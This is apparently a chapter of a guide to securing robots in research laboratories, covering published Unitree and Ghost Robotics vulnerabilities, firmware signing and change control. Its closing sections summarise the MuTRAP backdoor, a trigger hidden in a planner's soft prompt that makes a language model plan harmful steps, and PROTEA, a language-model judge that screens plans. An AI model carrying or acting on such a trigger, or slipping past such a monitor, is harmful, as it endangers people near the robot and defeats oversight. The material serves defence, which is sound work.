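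### Questions for the supplier

The best time to ask is before paying, while the supplier still has a reason to answer. The laboratory should get the answers in writing.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Updates | How long will security updates continue? Which version fixes each flaw that has a CVE number (the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability)? Can we install an update from a file? |
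| Accounts | Which accounts does each onboard computer have? Can we change every password, and what stops working if we do? |
| Radios | Which radio links does the robot have, including the hand controller and any mobile-phone modem? How do we turn each one off? |
| Cloud services | Which addresses does the robot contact, and what does it send? Can anyone connect to the robot through these services? How do they check who owns it? |
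| Reports of flaws | Who deals with them, and how soon do they reply? |

At the December 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented flaws in Unitree robots that they had exploited over Bluetooth, cloud services and LoRa, a long-range radio that few people would think to look for. They said one of the cloud flaws let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet.

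The question about ownership matters because a customer can't inspect the manufacturer's servers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuum cleaners and used one's digital certificate to control the other. The certificates had far too many permissions on the cloud service. SharkNinja fixed this on its own side in July 2026, and owners could have done nothing about it.

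A reseller may not know about a connection that the manufacturer never documented. Written answers are still useful because the laboratory can compare them with what it records.

### Starting the robot on an isolated network

The test network needs only a separate router, a computer that records the traffic, and a phone for the manufacturer's app. The phone should contain nothing personal, and the app should use an account that belongs to the laboratory. The robot should be on a stand or in a clear space, with someone beside the emergency stop. Other robots of the same make should be switched off or out of Bluetooth range.

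If the robot has a mobile-phone modem, someone should remove the SIM card, because traffic over the mobile network would bypass the recorder. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the US company Ghost Robotics, has two remote connections, Wi-Fi and 4G, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency. In software version 0.27.2, the robot's commands were unencrypted and required no login.

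The tester should first run the robot without internet access to see which functions work offline and to scan it for open ports, as in the internal scan described earlier. The tester then connects the router to the internet and repeats the session, because some programs start only when they find a connection. This connection should be a separate line or a mobile hotspot, so that any tunnel leads only to the test network, not the university's.

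### The hidden tunnel on the Unitree Go1

The Unitree Go1, a robot dog, would have passed a test run without internet access. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, it had a remote-access service that became active when the robot detected an internet connection. The service, CloudSail, creates a tunnel between two devices even if one is behind a router that uses network address translation.

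The flaw is CVE-2025-2894. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), explains that Unitree did not document the service or ask owners to agree to it. Anyone with a valid management key could use it to reach the robots, watch their cameras without logging in, and take full control if the owner had not changed the default password. They could also reach other machines on the robot's network.

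Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the tunnel on their own Go1s. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that they tested it on each other's robots. With a management key they had recovered, they could list 1,919 robots that had connected to the service at some point, of which only two were still active. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* adds that most connections came from Chinese addresses, but some came from the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. The figure of 1,919 measures past exposure and does not show that anyone attacked those robots, or that an outsider could have reached more than two of them in March 2025.

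Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about their suspicion on Twitter in December 2023. They published their findings on 21 March 2025, and Unitree revoked the key two days later. But the CloudSail program still started whenever the robots did, so a new key could have reopened the tunnel. AHA! advises owners to disable the program. Makris and Finisterre went further and told owners to take the robot off the network permanently and check their logs for signs of a break-in. A laboratory that needs the robot can disable the program, block the robot's internet access, and check after a restart that the program has not come back.

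People disagree about why the tunnel existed. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House of Representatives' committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security. Unitree kept quiet about the tunnel, enrolled robots around the world automatically, and gave key holders very broad access, all of which fits that view. Other evidence suggests the tunnel was a support tool that someone forgot to remove. The robots contained parts of an older, inactive tunnel program, and an unfinished page for paying for the tunnel suggests that Unitree may once have planned to sell remote access. The researchers wondered whether that page was only an excuse. Makris told Axios that they could not tell whether the tunnel was a planned backdoor or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

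Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Axios does not report whether the company meant the two researchers or someone else, so the statement is weak evidence of a malicious attack. Unitree also said that it had shut the service down, that such tunnels were common in robots, and that its newer models had a more secure version. These claims may be true, but they don't explain why owners were not told.

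As far as an outsider can judge, the abandoned code makes it somewhat more likely that the tunnel is a leftover tool. A laboratory would need to close it either way.

### Recording what the robot contacts

The router should log every domain name the robot looks up and every address and port it connects to, along with the time and the amount of data transferred. Encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic but not its destination or volume. The log should cover a restart, a normal working session, use of the phone app, and a night on the charger.

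The most detailed published example is the Unitree G1, the humanoid that sends a status report every five minutes. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre describe recording data from one for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. They captured the data inside the robot just before encryption, so they could read it. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes and contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and processor, memory and disk use. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting, and reconnected within seconds if the connection broke.

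At one report every five minutes, this comes to about 1.3 megabytes a day. The researchers also measured about 1.03 megabits per second on one connection, which is more than 8,000 times the average rate of the reports. They do not explain the difference. The higher rate may have been a short peak, or the robot may have sent other data.

The researchers call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", but acknowledge that their recording did not confirm that audio, video or maps left the building. They found that the robot made such data available on the local network and had software that could send video to a cloud service. Although this does not show that anyone listened in, it is a good reason to block the robot's internet access in a room where people discuss confidential work.

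Mayoral-Vilches, one of the researchers, also had a commercial interest as the founder of Alias Robotics. The company develops a security tool called CAI, and the paper concludes that humanoids need defences based on CAI. Makris and Finisterre did not work for the company. The interest is little reason to doubt the recorded reports, because another owner can repeat the measurement, but it is more reason to doubt the paper's broader warnings. The paper's comparison with other robots is also unreliable, because the paper says the G1 has no built-in secrets but also describes keys built into every unit.

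A ten-minute recording is long enough to catch a report sent every five minutes. If a program contacts its server only briefly once a day, a ten-minute recording made at a random time has about a 0.7% chance (10/1,440) of catching it. A laboratory should therefore record for at least 24 hours.

The tester then compares the addresses with the supplier's list. If nobody can explain an address, the tester blocks it and runs the robot's normal tasks again. If everything still works, the block should stay. A robot like the G1 reconnects by itself, so cutting the connection once is not enough.

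### Changing the default accounts

Each onboard computer may have its own accounts, so changing the password on one may not change it on the others. The tester should list the accounts on every computer, disable those that nobody needs, and give the rest long passwords that the laboratory uses nowhere else. The tester should then restart the robot and run it through its normal tasks, because some of its programs may depend on the old password. AHA! found that several of the manufacturer's scripts on the Go1 relied on the standard username and password.

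The manufacturer's app can also expose login details. In 2025, INCIBE reported that the app for the Vision 60 robot contained the passwords for the robot's Wi-Fi and remote login. They were encrypted, but researchers recovered them, and an outsider could use the remote login to take full control of the robot. A laboratory with such a robot should change both passwords and then check whether the app still works.

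If a password can't change, as on Baxter, a firewall can still limit remote login to one workstation.

The cloud account needs as much care as the accounts on the robot. If a student registers the robot with a private email address, the student may keep control of it after leaving. A used robot may still be registered to the previous owner's account. The laboratory should ask that owner to remove the robot from the account, and ask the manufacturer whether removing it also replaces the robot's keys.

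### UniPwn and UniBLEed

The router can't record Bluetooth traffic, so Bluetooth needs a separate check. A phone with a Bluetooth scanning app shows whether the robot still broadcasts over Bluetooth after set-up. The tester should scan again from the corridor, and once more after turning off the robot's Bluetooth radio.

UniPwn is the researchers' name for the flaws described earlier in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up program. UniBLEed is a later set of flaws that Olivier Laflamme found in the G1 EDU, the research and education version of the humanoid.

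| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU, firmware through 1.5.2 |
| Main faults | The same key in every robot; a login check that anyone with the key could pass; no filtering of Wi-Fi details | Set-up requests accepted without pairing; a cloud service that did not check ownership; a memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up |
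| Result | Root access | Root access to the computer that controls movement, cameras and speaker |
| Spread between robots | Researchers said it was possible | Laflamme tested it on two robots |
| Fix | Promised in September 2025; updates available in early October did not contain it | Cloud service fixed in July 2026; firmware fix reported but not independently confirmed |

The two sets of flaws lead to similar access but have different causes. On the firmware that Laflamme tested, the shared key was no longer enough and an outsider needed the individual robot's key, which suggests that Unitree had improved the design. But the company's cloud service would decrypt that key for anyone with a Unitree account. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classes the faults in the robot itself as missing authentication and writing outside the intended area of memory.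 This Bluetooth route is listed as CVE-2026-76640.

Laflamme also found a route that does not use Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes how an outsider on the same network could, without logging in, place a file where the robot would run it with root access. Turning Bluetooth off therefore does not protect an affected G1 EDU on a shared network.

Unitree also handled the two reports differently. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company about UniPwn in May 2025. Unitree replied in July that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the company then stopped answering and the researchers went public. On 29 September, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not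 fix the flaw.

Unitree fixed the cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's UniBLEed report and paid him $5,000. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, writes that Laflamme considered the cooperation close to ideal. A buyer should ask how the manufacturer handled its most recent report, because its handling of earlier ones may no longer be a good guide.

Both teams called their attack "wormable", meaning that it can spread from robot to robot by itself. The UniPwn researchers published a proof that only restarted a robot, while Laflamme had one G1 attack another in the same room. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread on only two.

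Whether such an attack keeps spreading depends on how many more robots each infected one reaches. If there are *n* vulnerable robots in range and the attack on each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of new infections is

R = n · p

The attack tends to grow only while R is above 1. Laflamme's test shows that *p* was above zero for two robots in one room. It is weak evidence about *p* across a corridor, and no evidence about how many G1s are usually near one another. With five identical robots in a room, *n* is 4, so an attack that works half the time would spread from one robot to two others on average. A laboratory with a single G1 and no others nearby faces little risk from a worm, though an outsider could still take over the robot directly.

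The change to the cloud service stopped the exact attack that Laflamme demonstrated. An outsider now needs access to the account that owns the robot, or a key obtained earlier. If a laboratory registers all five robots to one account, anyone who steals the account's password may get the keys to all of them. Separate accounts reduce this risk but give the laboratory more passwords to look after.

It is less clear whether the firmware is fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any version contained a fix, and on 2 September Хакер still considered the question open. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. Every version up to 1.5.2 is known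 to be vulnerable, so owners should install 1.5.5.0 and ask Unitree whether it fixes both CVEs. They should keep the robot on an isolated network with Bluetooth off until someone independent has tested the new version.

### The missing login on the Vision 60

A robot's own Wi-Fi network can be as dangerous as its Bluetooth. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's app:

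- CVE-2026-12989: anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi can open its control page without logging in, watch the cameras, move the robot, change its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.
- CVE-2026-12990: someone with a modified app can join the operator's session without the operator noticing.
- CVE-2026-12991: an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

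There is still no reported fix. Some vulnerability trackers may show one, because MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the official record of the third flaw, has a link labelled "patch". The link leads only to INCIBE's notice, and the record gives no solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no change in December. The records list no attacks that used the flaws.

Until there is a fix, the Wi-Fi password is the main barrier, so it should be long and known only to the people who operate the robot. Where the robot can work by cable, its Wi-Fi should be off. The cable connectors also need protection, because in the version that INCIBE described in 2025, the robot gave a network address to any device plugged in, and its ROS 2 programs did not require authentication.

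If the only stop button is on the tablet, an attacker who uses the flaw to disconnect the operator also leaves them unable to stop the robot. The laboratory needs a stop that works without the tablet and the network, and should test it with both switched off. If the robot has no such stop, it should move only inside a fenced area with no people in it.

### When the work depends on an open channel

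Sometimes the laboratory wants to close a channel that the robot needs to be useful. If the robot needs Bluetooth only for set-up, the laboratory can set it up in a room away from other people and robots, then turn off its Bluetooth radio. A cable may remove the need for Bluetooth, but it should connect to an isolated network.

A robot's radio can be hard to turn off. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth and use only isolated Wi-Fi, but he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." The laboratory should first ask the manufacturer for a supported way to turn the radio off, because changing the robot's system files may end the warranty and an update may undo the change. Attack programs from the internet are a bad way to get the necessary access, because they may contain malicious software.

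The G1's cloud chat service keeps a connection open to an outside server without checking the server's identity, according to *Cybersecurity AI*. A group studying how people talk to the robot could allow only that address during experiments, keep the robot in a separate zone, and tell participants where their words may go. The first two steps limit what an intruder can reach, but the server's identity would still go unchecked. Running speech recognition on the laboratory's own workstation avoids the connection, though it may take weeks to set up and work less well.

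Some channels, such as the radio link to a hand controller, have to stay open whenever the robot moves. The laboratory should then remove the battery after each session and use the safety controller to limit the robot's speed. If the remaining risk is still too high, the laboratory can do without the function or return the robot. The head of the laboratory, rather than a student working to a deadline, should make that decision.

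### Updating and checking again

An owner who stops checking a robot after an update can miss a flaw, because the update may close one route into the robot and leave another open. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws that Laflamme and another researcher found in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In version 1.1.7, someone on the robot's network could run programs with root access without logging in (CVE-2026-27509). In version 1.1.11, the researchers reached the same component by altering programs stored by the phone app (CVE-2026-27510).

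Before each update, the laboratory should write down the current version and check the update file's digital signature if there is one. Afterwards, it should read the version number from the robot, because an update can fail without an obvious error. It should also look up the published flaws again, because the manufacturer's list of changes may omit security changes, as it did when Unitree revoked the Go1's key without an announcement.

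The tester then repeats the 24-hour recording and compares the two lists of addresses. The tester also compares the open ports, accounts and radios, since an update may restore the factory settings. Most of this can run overnight, and the tester only has to investigate the differences. If the robot updates itself, someone should turn off automatic updates or block the update server between checks, so that the robot doesn't change without a new test. Delaying an important fix is also risky, so the laboratory should look for new updates at least once a month.

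### An acceptance record

The record should fit on one page, so that people will fill it in and the next person will read it. This example is for an imaginary four-legged robot, the Trotter 4, which Ana is responsible for.

| Check | What Ana found | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's answers | Security updates until 2030; two cloud addresses; no answer about remote support | Asked again, with a deadline of 30 November |
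| Start without internet, 2 November | Walking and cameras work; speech does not | Noted that the project does not need speech |
| 24-hour recording, 3 November | Five addresses: two from the supplier's list, a clock server, a speech service and one unexplained | Traced the unexplained address to a remote-support tunnel; disabled the tunnel and blocked all five; set up a clock server in the laboratory |
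| Accounts | The same default password on both onboard computers | Changed both; automatic charging stopped, so she restored the password on the second computer and limited its remote login to her workstation |
| Bluetooth | Still visible from the corridor after set-up | Turned it off in the settings; a second scan found nothing |
| Robot's own Wi-Fi | Camera page opens without a login | Turned it off; the robot now uses the Wi-Fi of the robot zone |
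| Hand controller | Its radio link has to stay on during use | Battery comes out after every session |
| Emergency stop | Works with the controller off and the network disconnected | None needed |
| Update from 2.3 to 2.4, 5 November | Bluetooth was on again; no new addresses, ports or accounts | Turned Bluetooth off and scanned again |
| Known flaws | None published for version 2.4 | Will check again on the first Monday of each month |
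| Still open | Default password on the second computer; supplier's answer about the tunnel | Ana will review both on 1 December |
| Decision, 6 November | Accepted for the robot zone, without internet access | Repeat the check after the next update, or by 1 May |

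## Preventing unapproved changes to firmware, settings and AI models

Ana's acceptance record describes the Trotter 4 as it was on 6 November, and it goes out of date as soon as someone changes the robot. People in a research laboratory change robots every day, so the laboratory needs to be able to identify unapproved changes and stop them from taking effect.

### What someone can change

| Part | Example of a harmful change | What people might notice |
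|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A modified update adds a hidden account | Often nothing |
| Operating system | A new start-up program sends camera images to an outsider | More network traffic |
| Research code | The grasping program ignores the force sensor | The gripper crushes soft objects |
| Calibration and control settings | The zero position of the shoulder moves by 2 degrees | The arm misses its target |
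| Safety limits | The speed limit rises from 0.25 to 1 metre per second | Nothing until a program asks for more speed |
| Model weights | Someone replaces the policy that moves the arm | Strange movements, perhaps only in rare situations |
| Prompts | An instruction to keep away from people disappears | Plans look normal but bring the robot too close |
| Training data | Someone adds misleading examples | Nothing until the next training run |

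Even a visible change may not look suspicious. If an arm reaches 0.8 metres, a 2-degree error at the shoulder moves the gripper by 0.8 × sin 2°, or about 2.8 cm. A student would probably put this down to wear and recalibrate the arm without checking whether someone had changed the setting.

The list should also cover phones and other devices that send programs to the robot. For example, the altered phone-app program that Laflamme and a colleague used against the Go2 ran when someone pressed a button on the hand controller. Failure First, a website about AI failures, reports that the app stored users' programs without a signature or integrity check. It warns that a malicious program in the app's community marketplace could take over any robot whose owner imported and ran it, but cites no case of this.

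### Why encrypting an update does not prove who made it

The simplest check on an update is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. It reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, the Unitree Go1 relied only on a checksum in firmware up to version Go1_2022_05_11.

Unitree also encrypts its update files, with the same key used to encrypt and decrypt them. Every robot needs that key to read an update, so anyone who extracts it from the robot's software can encrypt a file of their own. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that a robot accepts any correctly formatted file made with the key and cannot distinguish Unitree's files from those of an attacker or a hobbyist. The NVD record confirms that an unauthorised person can alter an update and that the robot will trust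 it.

According to the record, the flaw affects all of Unitree's current products as of 26 February 2026. NVD later added a product list naming seven versions of the Go1 and Go2, but the G1 humanoid's absence from that list does not show that it is safe. Andreas Makris, who found the flaw, published a tool that unpacks and rebuilds the files. AHA! warns that altered firmware could destroy a robot or leave a backdoor that later updates do not remove.

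The record documents a serious weakness for which a public tool exists, but no malicious attack. When it came out, nobody had publicly described a way to install altered firmware on a robot without the owner's knowledge. Its severity rating of 7.8 out of 10 assumes that the attacker has local access and that a user takes part.

AHA! did not warn Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. SentinelOne, a security company, found no public patch at the time and expected a fix to require a fundamental redesign. Owners should ask Unitree whether its current firmware checks signatures. Until the firmware does, one named person should download each update directly from the manufacturer and compare it with a copy that another laboratory downloaded separately. Matching copies could still both be fake, but an outsider would have had to deceive both laboratories.

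A laboratory can keep a Unitree robot on an isolated network and test each firmware update before using it. It therefore isn't limited to the choice Failure First describes, which is between updates that might reopen a backdoor and old firmware with known flaws. A police force that needs its robot outdoors has fewer options.

### How a signature solves the problem

A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and puts the public key, which can only check them, in every robot. To sign an update, the manufacturer calculates its *hash*, a number of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and then signs the hash.

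RSA, a common signature method, can be tried with very small numbers. Say the public key is the pair *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, the private key is *d* = 7, and the hash of the update is 4. The manufacturer calculates the signature *s*, and the robot uses the public key to get the hash back:

s = 4^7 mod 33 = 16

16^3 mod 33 = 4

The result matches the hash of the file, so the robot accepts the update. If an outsider alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, and the robot rejects the update. The outsider would need the private key to sign the altered file. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the key from the factors of 33, but a real *n* has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor it.

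Signatures also avoid the danger of giving every robot the same secret. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot robots, which each have their own cryptographic keys, with Unitree models whose credentials worked across a whole fleet. A public key can safely be the same in every robot, because someone who extracts it can't use it to sign anything.

### Secure boot, signed updates and old versions

A signature check on updates does not help if an outsider writes altered software directly to the disk. Secure boot therefore checks the software again each time the computer starts:

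1. The manufacturer stores a public key, or its hash, in a part of the processor that nobody can rewrite.
2. At power-on, the processor runs a small permanent program. This loads the bootloader, which starts the operating system, and checks its signature against the stored key.
3. The bootloader checks the signature of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel checks the other system files before using them.
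5. If a check fails, the computer stops or starts a recovery system.

Many computers leave out the fourth step, so an outsider with root access can still add a program to the start-up routine that will survive a restart. Even a complete chain does not remove flaws from signed software, so an outsider could still exploit a vulnerable policy server once it is running.

Most ordinary PCs accept boot software signed with Microsoft's key, and Microsoft signs the bootloaders of common Linux versions. A stranger may therefore be able to start the workstation from a Linux USB stick even with secure boot on. The laboratory should disable booting from USB and password-protect the start-up settings.

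A group that builds its own robot can often install its own secure boot key. On some onboard computers, installing the key is permanent, and a group that loses the matching private key can never install another signed system on that computer, so it should practise on a spare first. On a bought robot, usually only the manufacturer can set up secure boot, so the group should also ask about this before buying.

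A signed update for the Trotter 4, from version 2.3 to 2.4, might work like this:

1. The manufacturer signs the update, including the robot model and version number, on a computer with no network connection.
2. The robot checks the signature before unpacking the file.
3. It checks that the update is for this model and that the version is not below a minimum stored in protected memory.
4. It installs version 2.4 in a spare part of the disk and leaves version 2.3 in place.
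5. It restarts. If version 2.4 works, the robot raises the minimum to 2.4. If not, it goes back to version 2.3.

The minimum version number is necessary because older versions still have valid signatures. Without it, if version 2.4 fixed a serious flaw, an outsider could reinstall version 2.3 and use the flaw again. The bootloader also has to check the minimum, or someone could copy the old version straight to the disk.

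This protection also stops the owner from returning to an earlier version. If version 2.4 makes the robot walk differently halfway through a six-month experiment, the group may be unable to compare its new results with the earlier ones. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by keeping a separate security number and raising it only after serious fixes. Ana should still finish any running experiment or test the update on a second robot before installing it.

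### Reviewing changes and recording the approved state

The group's own code changes much more often than the firmware. Most groups already keep it in a version control system such as Git, which records each change and the account that made it. The laboratory can also require a review of each change and separate the right to develop code from the right to install it on the robot.

For example, Chloe writes a new grasping program on her laptop and tests it in simulation. Ben reads the change and approves it. Ana then installs it with a deployment account, the only account that can write to the robot's program folder. An outsider who steals Chloe's password can propose a change but can't put it on the robot. Nobody, including Ben and Ana, should approve their own change.

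This doesn't work if Chloe can also log in to the robot and edit the program there, which many researchers do because it is fast. Reviews also get worse before deadlines, when people approve long changes without reading them. Keeping each change small helps, as does reviewing changes to motor commands more carefully than changes to a plotting script.

Settings and prompts belong in the same system as the code. Important settings should also have an allowed range. If the normal gain K_p is 50, the motor program can check at startup that the value is between 40 and 60, and exit if it isn't. ROS 2 lets a programmer set such a range or make a setting read-only while the program runs. ROS 1 has no comparable protection against changes by other programs on the network, as the Brown researchers found with their Baxter robot.

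After each approved change, a script can list the firmware version and the hash of every program, settings file, prompt and model. Ana signs this list as the record of the laboratory's approved state. Another script compares the robot with the list every morning and keeps the motors off if anything differs. The cause will usually be a colleague who forgot to record a change, so somebody needs to investigate without assuming an attack.

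An outsider with root access could alter the comparison script or make the robot report the expected hashes. The script should therefore be part of the software that secure boot checks. If a robot lacks secure boot, staff can check it occasionally by starting its computer from a trusted disk and comparing the files from there.

### Keeping the safety limits separate

If an outsider raises the speed limit in the research code to 1 metre per second and the safety controller allows 0.25, the arm stops when it exceeds 0.25.

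This works only if the main computer can't change the safety controller's settings. Some robots load all their settings from one file over one connection, so an outsider who controls the main computer can change both limits. Changing the safety settings should require a physical key or a separate password that the deployment account does not have. Some industrial arms show a checksum of the safety settings on the teach pendant. Ana can copy it into the approved record and, before an experiment, check that the pendant still shows the same value.

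To test the separation, Ana can clear the area, set the software limit slightly above the safety limit and command a movement that falls between the two limits. The safety controller should stop the arm. Many small research robots have no safety controller, so the laboratory has to rely on weak motors, a fence or an empty room.

Speed and force limits also do not account for what the robot is holding. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second is fairly harmless when holding a sponge but dangerous when holding a knife. When the tool is sharp or hot, the safety controller should also keep the arm out of any area that people can reach.

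### Checking a model file

A model file can be many gigabytes long, and nobody can tell by reading its numbers whether someone has changed them. A laboratory can easily check by comparing the file's hash, a short number calculated from its contents, with the hash of the approved version. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, so the chance that a given altered file happens to have the same hash as the approved one is about 1 in 10^77.

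In an invented example, Ben trains a new policy for the robot arm. The file is 14 gigabytes, and its hash begins with 7c1e. He signs a record of the hash on a separate computer. Three weeks later, an outsider gets into the AI workstation through a notebook server and replaces the file with one of the same name and size. The next time the policy server starts, its loading program calculates a hash that begins with b093. Because this doesn't match the signed record, the program does not load the file, and the arm does not move. At a reading speed of 1 gigabyte per second, the check takes about 14 seconds.

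If Ben had saved the hash unsigned in a text file next to the model, the outsider could have replaced both. The signature prevents this as long as the private key is not on the workstation. The loading program must also load the same copy that it checked, because an outsider could otherwise swap the file between the check and the load. The outsider must not be able to edit the loading program either, so it belongs with the locked system files.

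Model files in some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can run programs when someone opens them. The safetensors format removes this danger because it holds only numbers and descriptions of them, but it has no effect on what the model has learned.

Now suppose Ben downloads a small add-on that adapts a language model to kitchen tasks, trained and signed by a research group he trusts. The signature is valid, the hash matches, and the robot completes all 50 of his test tasks. But someone who supplied training data to the group hid a trigger in that data. The add-on passes every check because it is exactly the file the group published.

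A signature shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but it provides no evidence about the training. Ben should therefore also record where the original model and the training data came from and who did the training. The record won't reveal the trigger, but if someone discovers the trigger later, the laboratory can quickly find every robot that uses the add-on.

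### Hidden triggers in a robot's planner

The Binghamton University researchers built a very similar attack in *MuTRAP*, which the IROS 2026 robotics conference accepted. They put the backdoor in a *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers that the robot sends with each request to adapt the large language model to its work. They left the model itself unchanged, so a laboratory that checked only the model would find nothing wrong. For Llama-2-7B, one of the models they used, the soft prompt had about 262,000 numbers, or 0.004% of the size of the model.

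The attacker has to supply the training data for the soft prompt or carry out the training, and then get a trigger word into a request after the robot is in use. The attacker needs no access to the robot's hardware or the large model.

The researchers trained soft prompts on 5,000 household tasks, such as making coffee, each with a list of steps. They used seven open models, from GPT2-Large to models with 8 billion parameters, and gave each one two triggers. When a request contained a trigger, the attack succeeded 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how rarely their plans included harmful steps.

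The 97.3% success rate counts steps rather than whole plans. The harmful ending had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), each worth a third of a plan's score. Even if every missing step was the last, which was the only dangerous one, about 92% of the plans contained it, so the attack was still very reliable.

The researchers had five of the models plan six tasks without triggers, then ran the plans in a household simulator. On average, the clean versions completed between 37% and 69% of the tasks, and the compromised versions between 45% and 71%. Success rates on individual tasks changed more. For example, GPT2-Large's success at petting a cat fell from 77% to 49%, but its success at other tasks rose, so a tester would have had little reason to suspect sabotage.

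Testing with random extra words might work better. In an experiment with ten triggers, other words also set off the attack up to 2.5% of the time. If that rate held elsewhere and the tests were independent, 119 requests with random words would have a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor. A laboratory can run these requests in simulation overnight. But the rate comes only from tests on GPT2-Large, and a better attack might have a lower one.

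If the laboratory has the training data, it can also read a random sample of it. In the main experiments, the attackers added each trigger to 10% of the examples, so a sample of 50 would miss a given trigger about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If only 1% of the examples contained a trigger, the same sample would miss them all about 61% of the time, and the reader would need 299 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The reader would easily recognise a plan that ends with cutting a hand, but might overlook one that puts a metal spoon in a microwave.

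The simplest protection may be to limit what people can type. If a robot does only 12 tasks, it can offer a menu and refuse free text, so an outsider cannot enter the trigger. This does not work for research on conversation with robots, where people have to be able to say anything.

*MuTRAP* covers no commercial models, because the researchers lacked access to them, and only household tasks, because they lacked suitable data for other fields. The robot demonstration with the plastic knife took place in a controlled laboratory. The paper discusses several possible defences but does not test any against the attack.

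### Checking plans before the robot moves

Some of the same researchers have tried to catch harmful plans before a robot carries them out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The method removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then gives the judge one step of the plan at a time. The judge updates the description after each safe step. If it classifies a step as malicious, the robot stops.

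The updates are meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a plan might have a robot pour bleach into a cup, do some other work, move the cup to a table, and later serve coffee in it. No single step looks very dangerous unless the judge has a record of what is in the cup.

To test the method, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The harmful steps came one after another in the easy cases and were separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The project's web page, *PROTEA*, gives a total of 1,438 plans in six categories, including fire, poisoning and the loss of important items.

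The researchers compared the step-by-step method with simply showing the judge the whole plan at once. They reported recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Laboratories will also want to know how often the judge stops a harmless plan. If all 750 harmless plans are in the total, the other 688 are harmful, and the rate of false alarms among harmless plans is

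F = recall × (688 / 750) × (1 / precision − 1)

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Harmless plans stopped, whole plan | Harmless plans stopped, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3% | 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7% | 39% |

For these three models, the more elaborate step-by-step checking caught no additional harmful plans but stopped many more harmless ones. The judges flagged ordinary steps, such as approaching a rubbish bin. The method also took about 25 seconds per plan with the fastest judge and more than three minutes with the slowest.

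The other three models did badly when given the whole plan. Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B caught 53.2%, and Phi-4 caught 50.7%. The step-by-step method improved their results substantially, even on hard plans. A laboratory should therefore try both methods with the model it plans to use. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one might do better. All six judges did worst on plans that involved losing important items, such as throwing away keys.

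Attacks are much rarer in practice than in the test set, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, GPT-OSS-120B would catch it 85.5% of the time when given the whole plan, but would also stop about 30 harmless plans. Only about 1 alarm in 36 would be real, and people may get so used to dismissing alarms that they dismiss the real one too. A laboratory can reduce the number of alarms by checking only plans that involve a knife, heat, chemicals or a person nearby.

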